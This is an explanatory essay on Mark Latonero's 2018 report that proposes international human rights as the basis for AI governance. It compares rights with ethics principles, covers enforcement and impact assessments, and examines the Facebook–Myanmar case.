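# Mark Latonero's Case for Human Rights as the Basis of AI Governance

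## The 2018 report and the human rights law behind it

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Mark Latonero, explains how international human rights can guide the development and governance of AI. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, published the report on 10 October 2018. Latonero mainly argues that human rights can serve as a "North Star" for AI, a fixed reference point for people in different countries and professions. He wrote for technology companies, governments, intergovernmental organisations, civil society groups, academics and the United Nations.

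Latonero sets out his argument in an executive summary, which the blog post *AI and Human Rights* (2018) reprints. First, if AI is to benefit the common good, its makers and users must at the very least avoid harming fundamental human values. Second, international human rights provide "a robust and global formulation of those values". Few people would dispute the first step, since it sets only a minimum. The argument depends mainly on the second, which holds only if human rights are in fact global and definite enough for an engineer or a regulator to use. Latonero presents rights as a tool against "an important class of risks and harms", but writes that they "cannot address all the present and unforeseen concerns" about AI.

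According to his Data & Society staff profile, *Mark Latonero*, he was a senior researcher at the institute with a doctorate in communication, and had led work on technology and human trafficking at the University of Southern California. He had also been an innovation consultant to the UN human rights office and had run field research in more than a dozen countries, including Bangladesh, Greece and Haiti. This experience may explain why his first recommendation is for companies to talk to local civil society groups in places where human rights concerns are high.

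### AI policy in 2018

In 2018, most AI systems were built for a single task. *Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Andersen's report for the digital rights group Access Now, describes the usual method, in which programmers give a system historical data and the system derives a rule for handling new cases. If the historical data are biased, the rule reproduces the bias. Such systems already supported decisions that could seriously affect people's lives. *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* (Su, 2022) lists criminal sentencing, bail, policing, hiring, credit scores and medical diagnosis among their uses in the United States.

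Companies and governments responded to concerns of this kind mainly with AI ethics principles, voluntary statements of values such as fairness or transparency. Microsoft issued a set in early 2018 that covered fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. Google followed in June, after a public backlash against its part in Project Maven, a US Defense Department project that used AI to study imagery with the aim of improving drone strikes. Su recounts that many people accused Google of publishing its principles only because of the backlash. The number of such statements grew quickly, and by April 2020 an inventory by the organisation AlgorithmWatch held 167.

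Human rights had little place in this activity. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a post on Data & Society's site, van Veen and Cath (2018) described them as "peripheral" to the debate and found the few references to them mostly tokenistic. Many company strategies did not mention human rights at all. For governments, they relied on a 2017 study of AI plans from the White House, the European Parliament and the UK House of Commons, which found no references to the human rights framework. This evidence comes from one side of the debate, since van Veen and Cath wanted human rights to play a larger part and the study came from the Oxford Internet Institute, where Cath worked. They acknowledged a partial exception in the European Commission's April 2018 promise of ethical guidelines "based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights", but doubted that this would mean much in practice.

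Van Veen and Cath also blamed human rights institutions for the neglect. UN experts had written about autonomous weapons, care robots for older people and the effect of AI on poor people in the United States, and the UN's High Commissioner for Human Rights had reported on AI and the gender digital divide. Beyond that, they found very little sustained work on AI by UN human rights bodies. Advocacy groups were starting to act. In May 2018 a coalition issued *The Toronto Declaration*, a statement on how machine learning can discriminate against people. It discussed human rights law alongside AI ethics and called that law "universal, binding and actionable".

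On 26 and 27 April 2018, Latonero and Melanie Penagos led a workshop on AI and human rights hosted by Data & Society. The participants, who included Access Now, came from large technology companies, civil society, universities, governments and international organisations. According to Data & Society's *Annual Report 2017–2018*, the guiding question was whether the human rights framework could effectively shape and govern AI from research through to deployment. The group discussed how human rights specialists and engineers could understand each other, how rights relate to ethics, what each sector could do, why legal remedies are complicated, and why AI harms vulnerable people most. Data & Society says a report from the meeting came out in the fall of 2018. Latonero's October report fits that description, and its recommendations cover much the same sectors.

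### The declaration, the treaties and the bodies that apply them

Modern human rights law begins with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR), which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948 in response to the atrocities of the Second World War. Its 30 articles include rights to life, liberty, privacy, freedom of expression and freedom from discrimination. People have long disputed whether these rights are universal or specifically Western. Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* that the drafting committee had members from China, Chile, the Soviet Union, Lebanon and India as well as the Western powers.

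The UDHR is a declaration and is not itself binding, but two 1966 treaties gave most of its contents legal force. The first, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, covers rights such as privacy, expression, fair trial and voting. The second, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, covers work, health, education and an adequate standard of living. Each covenant binds the states that ratify it. When Latonero wrote, the two leading AI powers had each ratified only one, the United States the first and China the second.

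Some human rights bind even states that have signed no treaty, because they have become customary international law, meaning rules that states generally follow in the belief that the law requires it. Prabhakaran and colleagues treat the UDHR and both covenants as customary law, which is a broader view than many international lawyers would accept. The bans on torture and slavery clearly have this status, but it is more debatable whether a right such as privacy does.

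The duties fall first on states. A state must respect rights, meaning its own police, courts and welfare offices may not violate them. It must also protect people from violations by others, including companies. Few of the rights that matter most for AI are absolute. A government may limit privacy, for instance, if a law permits the limit, the aim is legitimate, and the measure is necessary and proportionate to that aim. A court reviewing police use of face recognition would ask what law authorises it, what it is for, and whether the police could achieve the same aim with less intrusion.

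Courts and UN bodies work out what the rights mean in detail. Regional courts such as the European Court of Human Rights hear complaints against states and issue binding judgments, and national courts apply rights through constitutions and statutes. At the UN, a committee of independent experts monitors each covenant. It examines regular reports from the states that have ratified the covenant, publishes general comments on how to interpret particular articles, and hears complaints from individuals if the state has agreed to this. The Human Rights Council, made up of 47 states, appoints independent experts called special rapporteurs to investigate a theme or a country. In the Universal Periodic Review, governments question each UN member in turn about its human rights record, and civil society groups can submit evidence. The UN bodies rely mainly on publicity and diplomatic pressure, since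 they cannot fine a government or order a company to withdraw a product.

### Where companies stand

Private companies build most AI systems, and the covenants do not bind them directly. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, address this gap. People often call them the Ruggie Principles after John Ruggie, the Harvard political scientist who drafted them. They have three parts: states have a duty to protect people from abuses by business, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims need access to a remedy. The word "responsibility" is deliberate, because the Guiding Principles are not a treaty and no court can enforce them as such.

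They are still fairly specific about what a company should do. It should adopt a public policy on human rights, carry out human rights due diligence, and help to put right any harm it has caused or contributed to. Due diligence here means a continuing effort to find, prevent and account for harm the company may do to people's rights. Prabhakaran and colleagues stress that good intentions do not meet this standard, because a company has to find out how its technology will affect people.

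Suppose an employer buys a hiring system that ranks women below equally qualified men. A rejected applicant cannot sue the employer or the software company under the civil and political covenant. She can sue under a national anti-discrimination law if one covers her case. If none does, the state has arguably failed in its duty to protect her, and she may be able to complain to a UN committee, but only against the state. Under the Guiding Principles, both companies should have looked for the bias before anyone used the system, and both should help repair the harm, but she cannot use the Principles to compel them. Because it is national law that binds companies, the strength of a rights-based approach depends heavily on what governments enact.

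The corporate responsibility to respect human rights is still not clearly defined for AI. Lane's *Clarifying Human Rights Standards through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* later compared international, regional and national initiatives on AI. It concluded that many had made the law more certain, but that further clarification was "badly needed", above all on the responsibilities of the businesses that develop AI.

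### Moral claims, law and a movement

Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish three senses of "human rights". In the moral sense, human rights are claims that every person has simply by being human, whatever the local law. The philosopher Henry Shue, whom they cite, held that someone with a right can justifiably demand that society guarantee their enjoyment of some good against standard threats. In the legal sense, human rights are the treaties and institutions meant to make those claims effective. In the third sense, human rights are a social movement of campaigners and ordinary people who learn what their rights are, invoke them against those in power, and press for new ones. The movements for women's, indigenous and disability rights all changed accepted standards in this way.

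This distinction helps explain a phrase central to Latonero's case. He wrote that a frame built on human rights could give developers of AI "aspirational, normative, and legal guidance". The legal part refers to the treaties and the institutions around them. The aspirational part draws on the moral sense, and on the UDHR as a statement of what all countries should aim at. "Normative" is the loosest of the three words, since it can refer either to moral standards or to instruments like the Guiding Principles, which set out what companies ought to do without legally compelling them. On either reading, two of the three adjectives go beyond binding law, so "law instead of ethics" is a poor summary of the report. "Guidance" also suits the readers he had in mind, because most developers work for companies that the covenants don't directly bind. The phrase doesn't cover the social movement, which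 Latonero returns to in his recommendations.

### Contents and recommendations

Latonero applies this frame to controversies that were recent in 2018. According to his summary, reproduced in *AI and Human Rights*, he starts with nondiscrimination, equality, political participation, privacy and freedom of expression, and shows how AI systems had put each of them at risk. He adds a more hopeful case: designers who anticipate harm to people with disabilities can build systems that promote their rights. He then surveys several sectors and sees some momentum among large technology companies and civil society groups, but only a few examples, though significant ones, in government, academia and the UN. All five of the rights he starts with appear in the civil and political covenant. A few months earlier, Van Veen and Cath had urged the field to consider health, education and work as well as privacy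 and free expression. Latonero's selection goes beyond privacy and free expression but does not include those three.

Latonero makes recommendations for each group. Companies should open channels to local civil society groups and researchers. They should also work with researchers on human rights impact assessments, which are structured studies of how a system affects people's rights, throughout the life of an AI system. Researchers should adapt the method to AI, and toolkits should be developed for particular industries. Governments should acknowledge their human rights obligations, write a duty to protect fundamental rights into national AI policies, guidelines and "possible regulations", and argue for rights in multilateral bodies. Human rights were not written as technical specifications, so lawyers, policy makers, social scientists and engineers should work together to translate them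 into business models, workflows and product design. Scholars should study the value and limits of human rights law alongside ethics, human dignity approaches and humanitarian law, work through cases where rights conflict, and measure AI's actual effects on rights. UN investigators should continue to research and publicise harms, and UN leaders should take a central part in international debates on technology.

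These demands are mild for a report that rests on law. Latonero does not call for a new treaty or penalties, and he mentions regulating AI only as a possibility. He raises redress for victims, one of the three pillars of the Guiding Principles, once in the recommendations, where he asks UN officials and governments to evaluate whether existing international mechanisms for monitoring, accountability and redress are adequate for AI.

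## Why human rights rather than ethics principles

Latonero's executive summary contains only the first steps of the argument for basing AI governance on human rights. Other writers supplied the rest, some of them before his report came out. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. AI systems should at the very least avoid harming fundamental human values.
2. Human rights state those values in a form that people and governments accept worldwide.
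3. Human rights have a more settled meaning than words such as "fairness".
4. Human rights come with duty-bearers, who must respect them, and with institutions that can hold those duty-bearers to account.
5. Human rights should therefore be the baseline for AI governance.

The claims about harm and worldwide acceptance are Latonero's own. Van Veen and Cath published the claims about settled meaning and institutions five months before his report. Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna developed both of these claims in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight* (2019), as did Su later. Latonero is more hesitant about them. He points out that human rights are not technical specifications and leaves open whether the UN's mechanisms are adequate for AI.

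The added claims matter because Latonero's two claims don't by themselves favour human rights over ethics principles. A company could agree that AI should respect widely shared values and then write its own ethics code saying so. To show that human rights would work better, one has to compare them with ethics principles.

### Ethics washing

Supporters of human rights complained that ethics principles were vague and that nobody enforced them. Van Veen and Cath asked when a company's behaviour counts as "unfair", who the company answers to, and who decides that it has broken a principle. They considered Microsoft's proposed internal committee of senior officials a weak alternative to outside scrutiny. Yeung and colleagues called AI ethics an "empty vessel" that anyone, including the technology industry, could fill with their preferred content.

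These weaknesses make ethics washing easy, which means adopting ethics principles to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing conduct. Su says it can include ethics councils, in-house philosophers and funding for research on "fair" machine learning, because they can distract from broader criticism of a system's effects on society. Yeung and colleagues cite Paul Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission, who called the industry's ethics initiatives a "genius move" because they delayed work on legislation.

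Yeung and colleagues accept that self-regulation sometimes works. American nuclear operators regulated themselves effectively after the Three Mile Island accident because they were a "community of shared fate", in which one company's failure could damage all the others. AI companies, by contrast, compete in markets where the first to launch can gain a lasting advantage, so voluntary restraint may be expensive. This seems a good reason to distrust company codes, though Yeung and colleagues claim "overwhelming evidence" of broken promises and cite only a parliamentary report on Facebook. Their criticism also applies to codes that companies write for themselves, and gives little reason to reject ethics as a discipline.

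### Replacement, floor or resource

People who accept most of the argument disagree about its implications. The most ambitious conclusion is that human rights should replace ethics as the framework for governing AI. Saslow and Lorenz come closest to this in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights* (2019). They consider self-regulation through ethics unclear and unenforced, so they want the debate to focus on human rights instead of ethical principles. SNV, the German think tank that published their brief, cites Amazon's recruiting algorithm, which was biased against women, as an example of the harm at stake.

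A more moderate conclusion is that human rights set a minimum that every AI system must meet, while ethics can set higher standards. Pizzi, Romanoff and Engelhardt take this view in *AI for Humanitarian Action* (2021), which draws on expert consultations about AI in humanitarian work and calls international human rights law an "essential baseline". Jones's 2023 paper for Chatham House, the London policy institute, takes a similar view. It advises companies to continue promoting AI ethics, but also to bring human rights specialists into their ethics teams and to use human rights as those teams' common language. CircleID's *What Would a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance Look Like* (2023) argues that ethics is useful as a complement to human rights, but as a substitute it could encourage standards that lack consensus or even conflict with existing rights law.

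The most cautious conclusion is that human rights are one resource among several for AI governance. Su sees a role for them but recommends "tempered expectations".

Latonero's text best fits the view that human rights are a floor for AI governance rather than a replacement for ethics. In the summary that *AI and Human Rights* reprints, he sets only a minimum. He also asks academics to study how ethics interacts with human rights law, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted to replace ethics. His "North Star" image does suggest a larger role for human rights, in which they guide AI governance throughout instead of only ruling some things out. But replacing ethics would also require the claim that nothing outside human rights matters in governing AI, which he denies.

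### Do people everywhere accept human rights?

Critics have long objected that human rights express Western values and don't accommodate local ones. The chapter *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights* extends this concern to AI. Prabhakaran and colleagues answer two versions of it. One comes from cultural relativists, who argue that moral norms differ so much that a practice one society considers a violation may be lawful in another. Prabhakaran and colleagues reply with the political theorist Jack Donnelly's idea of "relative universality". On this view, the UDHR is a minimal response to values that most cultures share and to the threats that modern institutions pose to human dignity, and communities can add to it. Prabhakaran and colleagues also cite evidence of support for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

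Other critics regard human rights as a form of neo-imperialism. Prabhakaran and colleagues concede that Western states and campaign groups have sometimes used rights strategically, and that rights still carry this legacy. But anti-colonial movements and opponents of authoritarian governments have also used rights, and people from the Global South helped build the institutions that enforce them. This is a good answer to the claim that rights serve only Western power, but it doesn't show that people in different countries interpret rights in the same way.

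Smuha (2020), in *Beyond a Human Rights-based Approach to AI Governance*, also rejects the charge of Western bias. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), she does so partly because nations across the world agreed on the UDHR. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the UN had only 58 members in 1948 and most of Africa was under colonial rule. The 1966 covenants are better evidence because many more countries helped shape them.

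Even real agreement on a text can be shallow. Su notes that China's first national statement on AI ethics, in 2021, referred to respect for "human rights and the fundamental interests of humankind", but she also describes how Chinese companies' face recognition supported mass surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Still, ethics principles have a weaker claim to be global than human rights do. Su cites a survey of AI ethics guidelines in which African and Latin American countries were not represented.

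One of Yeung and colleagues' arguments makes it harder to defend human rights as universal. They say human rights suit AI because these rights are part of constitutional democracy, whereas the values in most ethics codes have been "plucked out of the air". This may persuade a European government, but it gives a one-party state little reason to agree. Latonero avoids the problem by basing his case on human dignity, "regardless of country or jurisdiction".

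### Settled meanings and rights in conflict

Su illustrates the problem of meaning with the word "fairness". The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has identified at least 21 definitions of it, each with its own political assumptions. Courts, governments and local campaigners have argued for decades over what equality and non-discrimination require, and Su thinks this has narrowed the possible meanings to an intelligible range. The advantage is modest, because a ruling that an employer discriminated against women will not usually settle which of the 21 definitions an engineer should program.

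Many people in AI complain that human rights are themselves too vague. According to the Montreal institute's account, Smuha replies that abstraction is useful because a general principle can cover technology nobody foresaw, and that repeated application gradually turns principles into rules. This reply is sensible, but it weakens the claim that the meaning of human rights is already settled. For new uses of AI, rights law more often provides an established way to reach an answer than the answer itself.

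The philosopher Cansu Canca objects that human rights sometimes give no guidance when they conflict. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, was responding to a 2018 report from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rather than to Latonero. The report assessed AI systems against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR), and she takes up its example of AI for medical diagnosis. Better diagnosis serves the rights to life and an adequate standard of living, but building the tool requires patients' data, which affects their right to privacy. If engineers can protect privacy completely, there is no conflict, and utilitarian or Kantian ethics would have recommended the same solution. If they can't, the UDHR doesn't specify how much privacy to give up for faster progress. Ethical theories at least offer a method. A utilitarian would compare the total harms, a Kantian would ask what respect for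 patients requires, and a theorist of justice would look at which groups gain and lose.

Yeung and colleagues answer this kind of objection by pointing to the law developed since the UDHR. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, courts settle conflicts between rights by asking whether a restriction is lawful, has a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. Courts may, for example, allow limits on freedom of expression to protect other people's privacy or reputation. The many rulings that apply this test show how to reason about new cases. Ethics codes, by contrast, often don't mention that their values can conflict, and sometimes suggest only consulting an ethics expert.

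A hate-speech filter shows the limits of the test. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite research which found that automated systems were more likely to label African American Vernacular English as toxic. If a platform's filter wrongly removes 2% of harmless posts in standard English and 6% in this dialect, the dialect's speakers lose more of their freedom of expression than others do, which also engages their right to be free from discrimination. But the people whom hate speech targets have rights to security and to protection from incitement, and some of them may belong to the same community as the speakers.

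Protecting people from hate speech is a legitimate aim, and a filter that catches much of it serves that aim. The next question is whether the platform could do so with less damage to the speakers. It could retrain the filter on examples labelled by dialect speakers, or send doubtful posts to human moderators, although moderators have their own biases and may defer to the filter. If such measures would reduce the 6% at reasonable cost, the platform can't justify the present filter. But even after every improvement, the platform may only be able to spare more harmless posts by letting more abuse through. Someone must then decide how many wrongful removals are acceptable to stop one more threat. The legal test requires that number to be proportionate but doesn't supply it. The test was also designed for governments, and a private platform has no obvious equivalent of a law that authorises the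 restriction.

Canca is therefore right about the UDHR, and partly right about human rights law, because judging what is proportionate involves ethical reasoning. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants rights to replace ethics, but a much smaller one for the idea of rights as a floor, since the test did rule out a filter with an avoidable bias. Canca calls the UDHR a good tool for starting to explore what might be wrong with an AI system. Her alternative also has a problem, because utilitarians and Kantians may disagree about the filter and ethics has no court to decide between them.

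### Inequality and other matters that rights leave out

The historian Samuel Moyn has called human rights "a powerless companion" to the growing gap between rich and poor. Su applies his criticism to AI. Human rights cases usually concern a wrong to an individual, so they may leave the surrounding economic system untouched. When a British man challenged police use of face recognition, he could rely on his right to private life, but that right didn't cover the wider trade in personal data that makes such technology common. Similarly, someone who loses welfare benefits through an automated decision can demand a fairer decision, but that doesn't challenge the policy of cutting welfare through automation. Su also cites studies from the Global South that found court cases on social rights tended to benefit the middle and upper classes more than the poor.

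Smuha denies that human rights are too individualistic. One of her reasons, as the Montreal institute reports it, is that healthy, free and educated individuals make society better off as a whole. This doesn't fully answer Moyn, because everyone could reach a decent minimum while inequality continued to grow. Su's better reply is that courts and regulators can take a wider view. One of Su's examples is the 2021 finding by Canadian privacy regulators that Clearview AI, an American face recognition company, had subjected Canadians to mass surveillance. The regulators were applying Canadian privacy laws, so the finding is only indirect evidence about international human rights law. More relevantly, Su also notes that the European Court of Human Rights has sometimes required states to change their institutions as well as compensate a victim.

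Prabhakaran and colleagues concede more, agreeing that the language of rights may not adequately express some collective goods and questions of distribution. They say the same about animals and other non-human life, which critics accuse human rights of neglecting. They claim only that respect for human rights is "necessary but not sufficient" for ethical AI. This reply works well if human rights are a minimum standard, but it would defeat an argument for replacing ethics principles with human rights.

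Military AI is another area that human rights alone cannot fully govern. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems* (2025) argues that AI's effects extend beyond traditional human rights into other areas of international law, such as the humanitarian law that governs armed conflict.

### Who enforces them?

Van Veen and Cath describe a global network of UN bodies, courts, national institutions and campaigners where people can take complaints about AI. They think the network responds faster than its critics believe, and that governments and companies fear being known as human rights violators. Su is less confident. She writes that international enforcement beyond stigma is "nonexistent", although regional systems such as Europe's may do better. She sees no clear legal remedy against a company whose face recognition helps the police monitor Uyghurs.

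National courts have achieved more. Su describes an algorithm in Arkansas that drastically cut nursing care for severely disabled people, leaving some for hours without food, medicine or access to a toilet. A court blocked its use. In the British face recognition case, the court ruled that the police had violated human rights and data protection law, though it didn't ban the technology. No court could have granted these remedies for breach of a voluntary ethics code. But the Arkansas case was decided on state administrative procedure, so it supports relying on law rather than ethics principles but doesn't show that the law has to be human rights law.

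Smuha defends human rights against the charge that they are "too Western, too individualistic, too narrow in scope and too abstract", but she thinks calling for a rights-based approach is no longer enough. She wants clarity on how rights apply to AI and how people can enforce them, specific legal rules where needed, stronger enforcement, and social conditions that let people enjoy their rights. Without these, she warns, the approach may fall short of its purpose. On her account, then, the claim about institutions partly describes work still to be done.

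Risse's more recent *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* suggests that this programme faces large political obstacles. Risse argues that regulation serves human rights only if one jurisdiction has the power to enforce rules on the main AI developers, a large share of the technology, and a real commitment to rights. In his view, no major power has all three. China has the enforcement power and the technology, but party control overrides rights. The United States has the technology but governs it weakly. The European Union has the strongest commitment to rights but builds few of the leading systems, and Access Now complains that even its new AI laws are full of exemptions.

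Su hopes that a shared human rights framework would make it harder for companies to exploit differences between national rules. The framework can only do this if powerful states apply it, and Risse gives reasons to doubt that they will, although he thinks each of the three powers could in principle meet all his conditions. But any international standard has this problem, and AI ethics principles have even less force behind them.

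### Turning rights into metrics

Companies can appear to respect human rights without doing so, much as they can with ethics. Su worries that human rights impact assessments and audits reduce rights to indicators, and that being measured then becomes an end in itself. In one of her examples, an outside auditor reported in 2015 that the risk of child labour at the Canadian company Nevsun's Bisha mine in Eritrea was "remote". In 2020 Canada's Supreme Court allowed Eritrean workers who alleged torture to pursue their case against Nevsun in Canada. The auditor's statement and the lawsuit concerned different abuses, and the court did not decide whether the allegations were true. But the example suggests that a reassuring finding on one indicator may reveal little about the others. Su makes a similar criticism of the assessment that Facebook commissioned of its operations in Myanmar.

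She adds that a company could use its paperwork as a defence against the people its system has harmed, and that assessments tend to leave out the question of whether anyone should build the system at all. She thinks this way of using human rights law may in some cases be as weak as relying on ethics codes.

Yeung and colleagues propose making empty compliance harder by legally requiring developers to demonstrate to an independent regulator that their systems respect human rights. They base this on the "safety case" used in offshore oil drilling, in which an operator identifies the hazards, explains how it will control them and gives its evidence. The regulator can reject the case. The operator must also do whatever is reasonably practicable to control hazards, so completing a checklist isn't enough. For high-risk AI, developers would have to consult the people affected. Yeung and colleagues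 acknowledge a known weakness of safety cases: an operator who sets out to show that a system is safe may overlook evidence that it isn't. Their proposal also depends on a regulator with enough money and expertise to challenge large companies.

Catriona Gray raises a further objection to relying on experts in *Critically Embracing Human Rights Frameworks in AI*. She argues that specialists who assess AI may concentrate on short-term harms they can calculate and miss more diffuse ones. They may also overlook people who don't describe their problems in terms of human rights. Gray criticises Smuha for looking to human rights for moral certainty. She values rights partly because people can use them to challenge authority, including a state's authority to use biometric surveillance at all. She does not want to abandon rights-based governance, but she follows the legal scholar Martti Koskenniemi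 in seeing a good case for some human rights experts to stay outside the administration as watchdogs and critics.

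## Applying human rights to an AI system

Latonero applies human rights to AI by restating recent controversies as questions about rights and by recommending human rights impact assessments so that companies can find such problems earlier. Three years later, he tested these assessments himself on Facebook's conduct in Myanmar.

### From controversies to rights questions

People usually describe an AI controversy by what the system got wrong. Treating it as a human rights question also means asking whose right is at risk and who has a duty to that person. Latonero does this for the five rights he starts with, and later writers illustrate the approach with examples.

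On nondiscrimination, *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI* (Latonero and Agarwal, 2021) describes a 2018 study of commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The systems were more accurate for men than for women and for lighter skin than for darker skin, and they were much less accurate for darker-skinned women. These differences in accuracy become a question of rights once someone uses such a system to make decisions about people. A government that used one at a border would have a legal duty not to treat darker-skinned women worse. A private employer would have only the responsibility in the UN Guiding Principles, unless national law added more.

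Equality is closely related, but it also covers rules that look neutral. Suppose a bank scores every loan applicant partly by postcode. If an ethnic minority lives mostly in a few poor districts, the bank will refuse applicants from that minority more often, even though the rule is the same for everyone. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees everyone equal protection of the law, so governments need laws that cover such cases.

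An AI system can harm privacy through what it infers as well as what it collects. Chatham House warns that AI may work out someone's sexual orientation or health from other data without their knowledge, and that others may then use the profile to decide on healthcare, benefits, jobs or insurance. It also warns that companies or campaigns can use personal data to target political messages at people's weaknesses. Such targeting affects political participation as well as privacy, though it is hard to show that it deprived any one voter of a free choice.

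Freedom of expression is difficult to apply because the state may threaten it as well as protect it. A law that fines platforms for leaving hate speech online protects the people the speech targets, but it also gives platforms a reason to delete lawful posts.

Latonero's more hopeful example was disability. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that automatic captioning could give people with disabilities better access to education. They make a similar point about health. The economic and social covenant grants a right to the "highest attainable standard" of health, and what is attainable depends on a country's means. If AI makes diagnosis cheaper, the standard rises, and the right to health may come to include access to AI services. On this view, human rights sometimes require a government to use AI. Prabhakaran and colleagues add that the obstacles to people's rights are often political, so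 a new tool may not remove them.

### How an impact assessment works

The Guiding Principles tell companies to assess their effects on human rights but do not prescribe a method. Consultants developed the usual method over decades of work in industries such as clothing and mining. It resembles an environmental impact assessment, except that the benchmarks come from human rights law. Latonero and Agarwal point out that these benchmarks limit the trade-offs a company can accept. For instance, a company could not use evidence that most users are happier to justify a filter that silences a minority.

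Prabhakaran and colleagues' example of a hypothetical platform, where people write and read each other's posts and software removes the harmful ones, helps to show what each step involves:

1. The assessors set the scope, meaning the product, the country and the stage of development. They could study the filter alone, or include the software that ranks posts and the staff who review them.
2. They identify the rights-holders, the people whose rights the system may affect. On the platform these are the creators of posts, the people addressed, the wider audience, the "referents" whom the posts are about, and the moderators. The platform's owners have a stake in the outcome, but their human rights are not at risk.
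3. They work out which rights are at risk for each group and how severe the harm would be. The Guiding Principles judge severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to put right. Incitement to attack a community would rank far above the wrongful deletion of a joke.
4. They consult the people affected and local groups who know them. Latonero and Agarwal argue that such groups notice effects that officials thousands of miles away could not know about.
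5. The company acts on the findings. It might retrain the filter, hire reviewers who speak the language, or decide not to launch.
6. The company publishes the assessment, so that outsiders can check what the assessors examined and what they left out.
7. The assessors return at regular intervals, and whenever the product or the political situation changes.

The early choices matter most, because if the assessors leave the ranking software out of the scope, they are unlikely to add it at a later step.

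### What this adds to a fairness test

A statistical fairness test compares a system's scores or errors across groups. Prabhakaran and colleagues give two examples from Perspective API, a widely used tool that scores text for toxicity. It gave "I am a deaf person" a score of 0.44 and "I am a person" 0.08. It gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69. A platform that hid everything scoring above 0.4 would hide the harmless sentence about being deaf.

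The test measures a gap of 0.36 in the first pair and 0.21 in the second, but judging how much either gap matters requires knowing who loses by it. The first gap harms deaf people in two ways. As referents, they become less visible in public discussion, which may affect how others treat them. As creators, they lose some of their freedom of expression, because they are more likely than other people to write about deafness. In the second pair, Timberlake himself loses very little. The gap mostly affects people who want to write about him, and they are unlikely to belong to a group that discrimination law protects. If the name were that of a religious leader, however, the same gap could silence followers of one religion.

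How a platform uses the scores can even reverse the effect. If the filter deletes posts, a group whose name raises the score is harmed. If the filter only sends posts to human moderators, who read the highest-scoring ones first, abuse aimed at that group may come down sooner. A fairness test of the filter would not measure the harm to those moderators, who spend their days reading distressing material and have a right to "just and favourable conditions of work".

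Human rights also widen the list of groups to check for unfair treatment. Prabhakaran and colleagues observe that research on fairness in AI draws heavily on American law and so concentrates on race and gender, whereas the Universal Declaration also names language and religion. Of 138 papers and abstracts from a leading conference on fairness in 2019 and 2020, they found that only one research paper and two tutorials engaged with human rights scholarship. They also cite a survey of 146 papers on bias in language software, few of which looked closely at why the bias was harmful or whom it harmed.

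The human rights analysis still needs the statistics, because without the scores nobody would have known that the word "deaf" made a difference. Latonero and Agarwal describe a sensible division of labour, in which technical tests find a bias and human rights law helps decide whether it is unlawful.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Until the early 2010s, only about 1% of people in Myanmar used the internet. After the government deregulated telecommunications, mobile access reached 56% by 2015, and many people went online mostly through Facebook, which became their main source of news. The country was emerging from decades of military rule, but the army still held great power and the authorities often jailed journalists. The Rohingya, a Muslim minority, had no citizenship and could not vote.

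Monks, soldiers and officials used Facebook to spread invented stories about the Rohingya. In 2016 and 2017 the army drove them out of Rakhine state with killings, rape and arson, and more than 650,000 fled. A UN fact-finding mission recommended in 2018 that Myanmar's military face prosecution for genocide. Its investigators thought social media, and Facebook in particular, had played a "determining role" in spreading hatred.

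Civil society leaders from Myanmar travelled to Facebook's California headquarters several times between 2015 and 2017 and warned the company about the posts, comparing them to the radio broadcasts that incited killings in Rwanda. In April 2018 they wrote an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, linking messages on Facebook's service to at least three violent incidents. When US senators questioned him that month, Zuckerberg promised dozens more Burmese-speaking reviewers and changes to the product, and repeatedly mentioned AI tools.

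The participants in Latonero's April 2018 workshop discussed the case two weeks later. The briefing for them, Data & Society's *Social Media, Artificial Intelligence, and Hate Speech in Myanmar* (2018), suggested that AI could help flag suspicious posts but that nobody should trust it to remove them, because it could not follow the nuances of hate speech. That was a fair description of the filters of 2018, although language models have since become much better at reading context. The more lasting problem is the legal one Data & Society noted, that hate speech has no internationally agreed definition. Even if a filter understood every post, someone would still need to decide what to remove. One question for the participants was whether the Guiding Principles were enough for such a case, or whether companies needed new principles for AI.

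Facebook hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a non-profit consultancy, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, and published the full result in November 2018. BSR followed the standard method of consulting people in the country, reviewing the rights at risk, and applying the three categories in the Guiding Principles, which distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it through a business relationship. A company is expected to help repair a harm only if it caused or contributed to it.

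Latonero and Agarwal think BSR missed the two most important things. First, it did not discuss how News Feed, the software that chose which posts each user saw, affected human rights. By their account, News Feed favoured posts likely to get likes, comments and shares, which suited Facebook's advertising business but could also amplify sensational falsehoods. Second, BSR did not mention the decades of state persecution of the Rohingya, although under the Guiding Principles companies should deal with the most severe harms first. It did not refer to the Rohingya even under the right to nondiscrimination. BSR recommended that Facebook use its influence by enforcing its Community Standards, the rules for users, and improving digital literacy.

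Latonero and Agarwal read BSR's assessment as concluding that Facebook had neither caused nor contributed to human rights harms in Myanmar. They object that BSR's approach shifted responsibility from the company, which designed the product and chose to enter the market, to the people who broke Facebook's rules. John Ruggie, who drafted the Guiding Principles, took a stricter view. Ten days after Facebook published the assessment, he wrote that a company might unwittingly get one or two severe cases wrong, but that if it persistently refused to make substantial changes, it was contributing to the harm.

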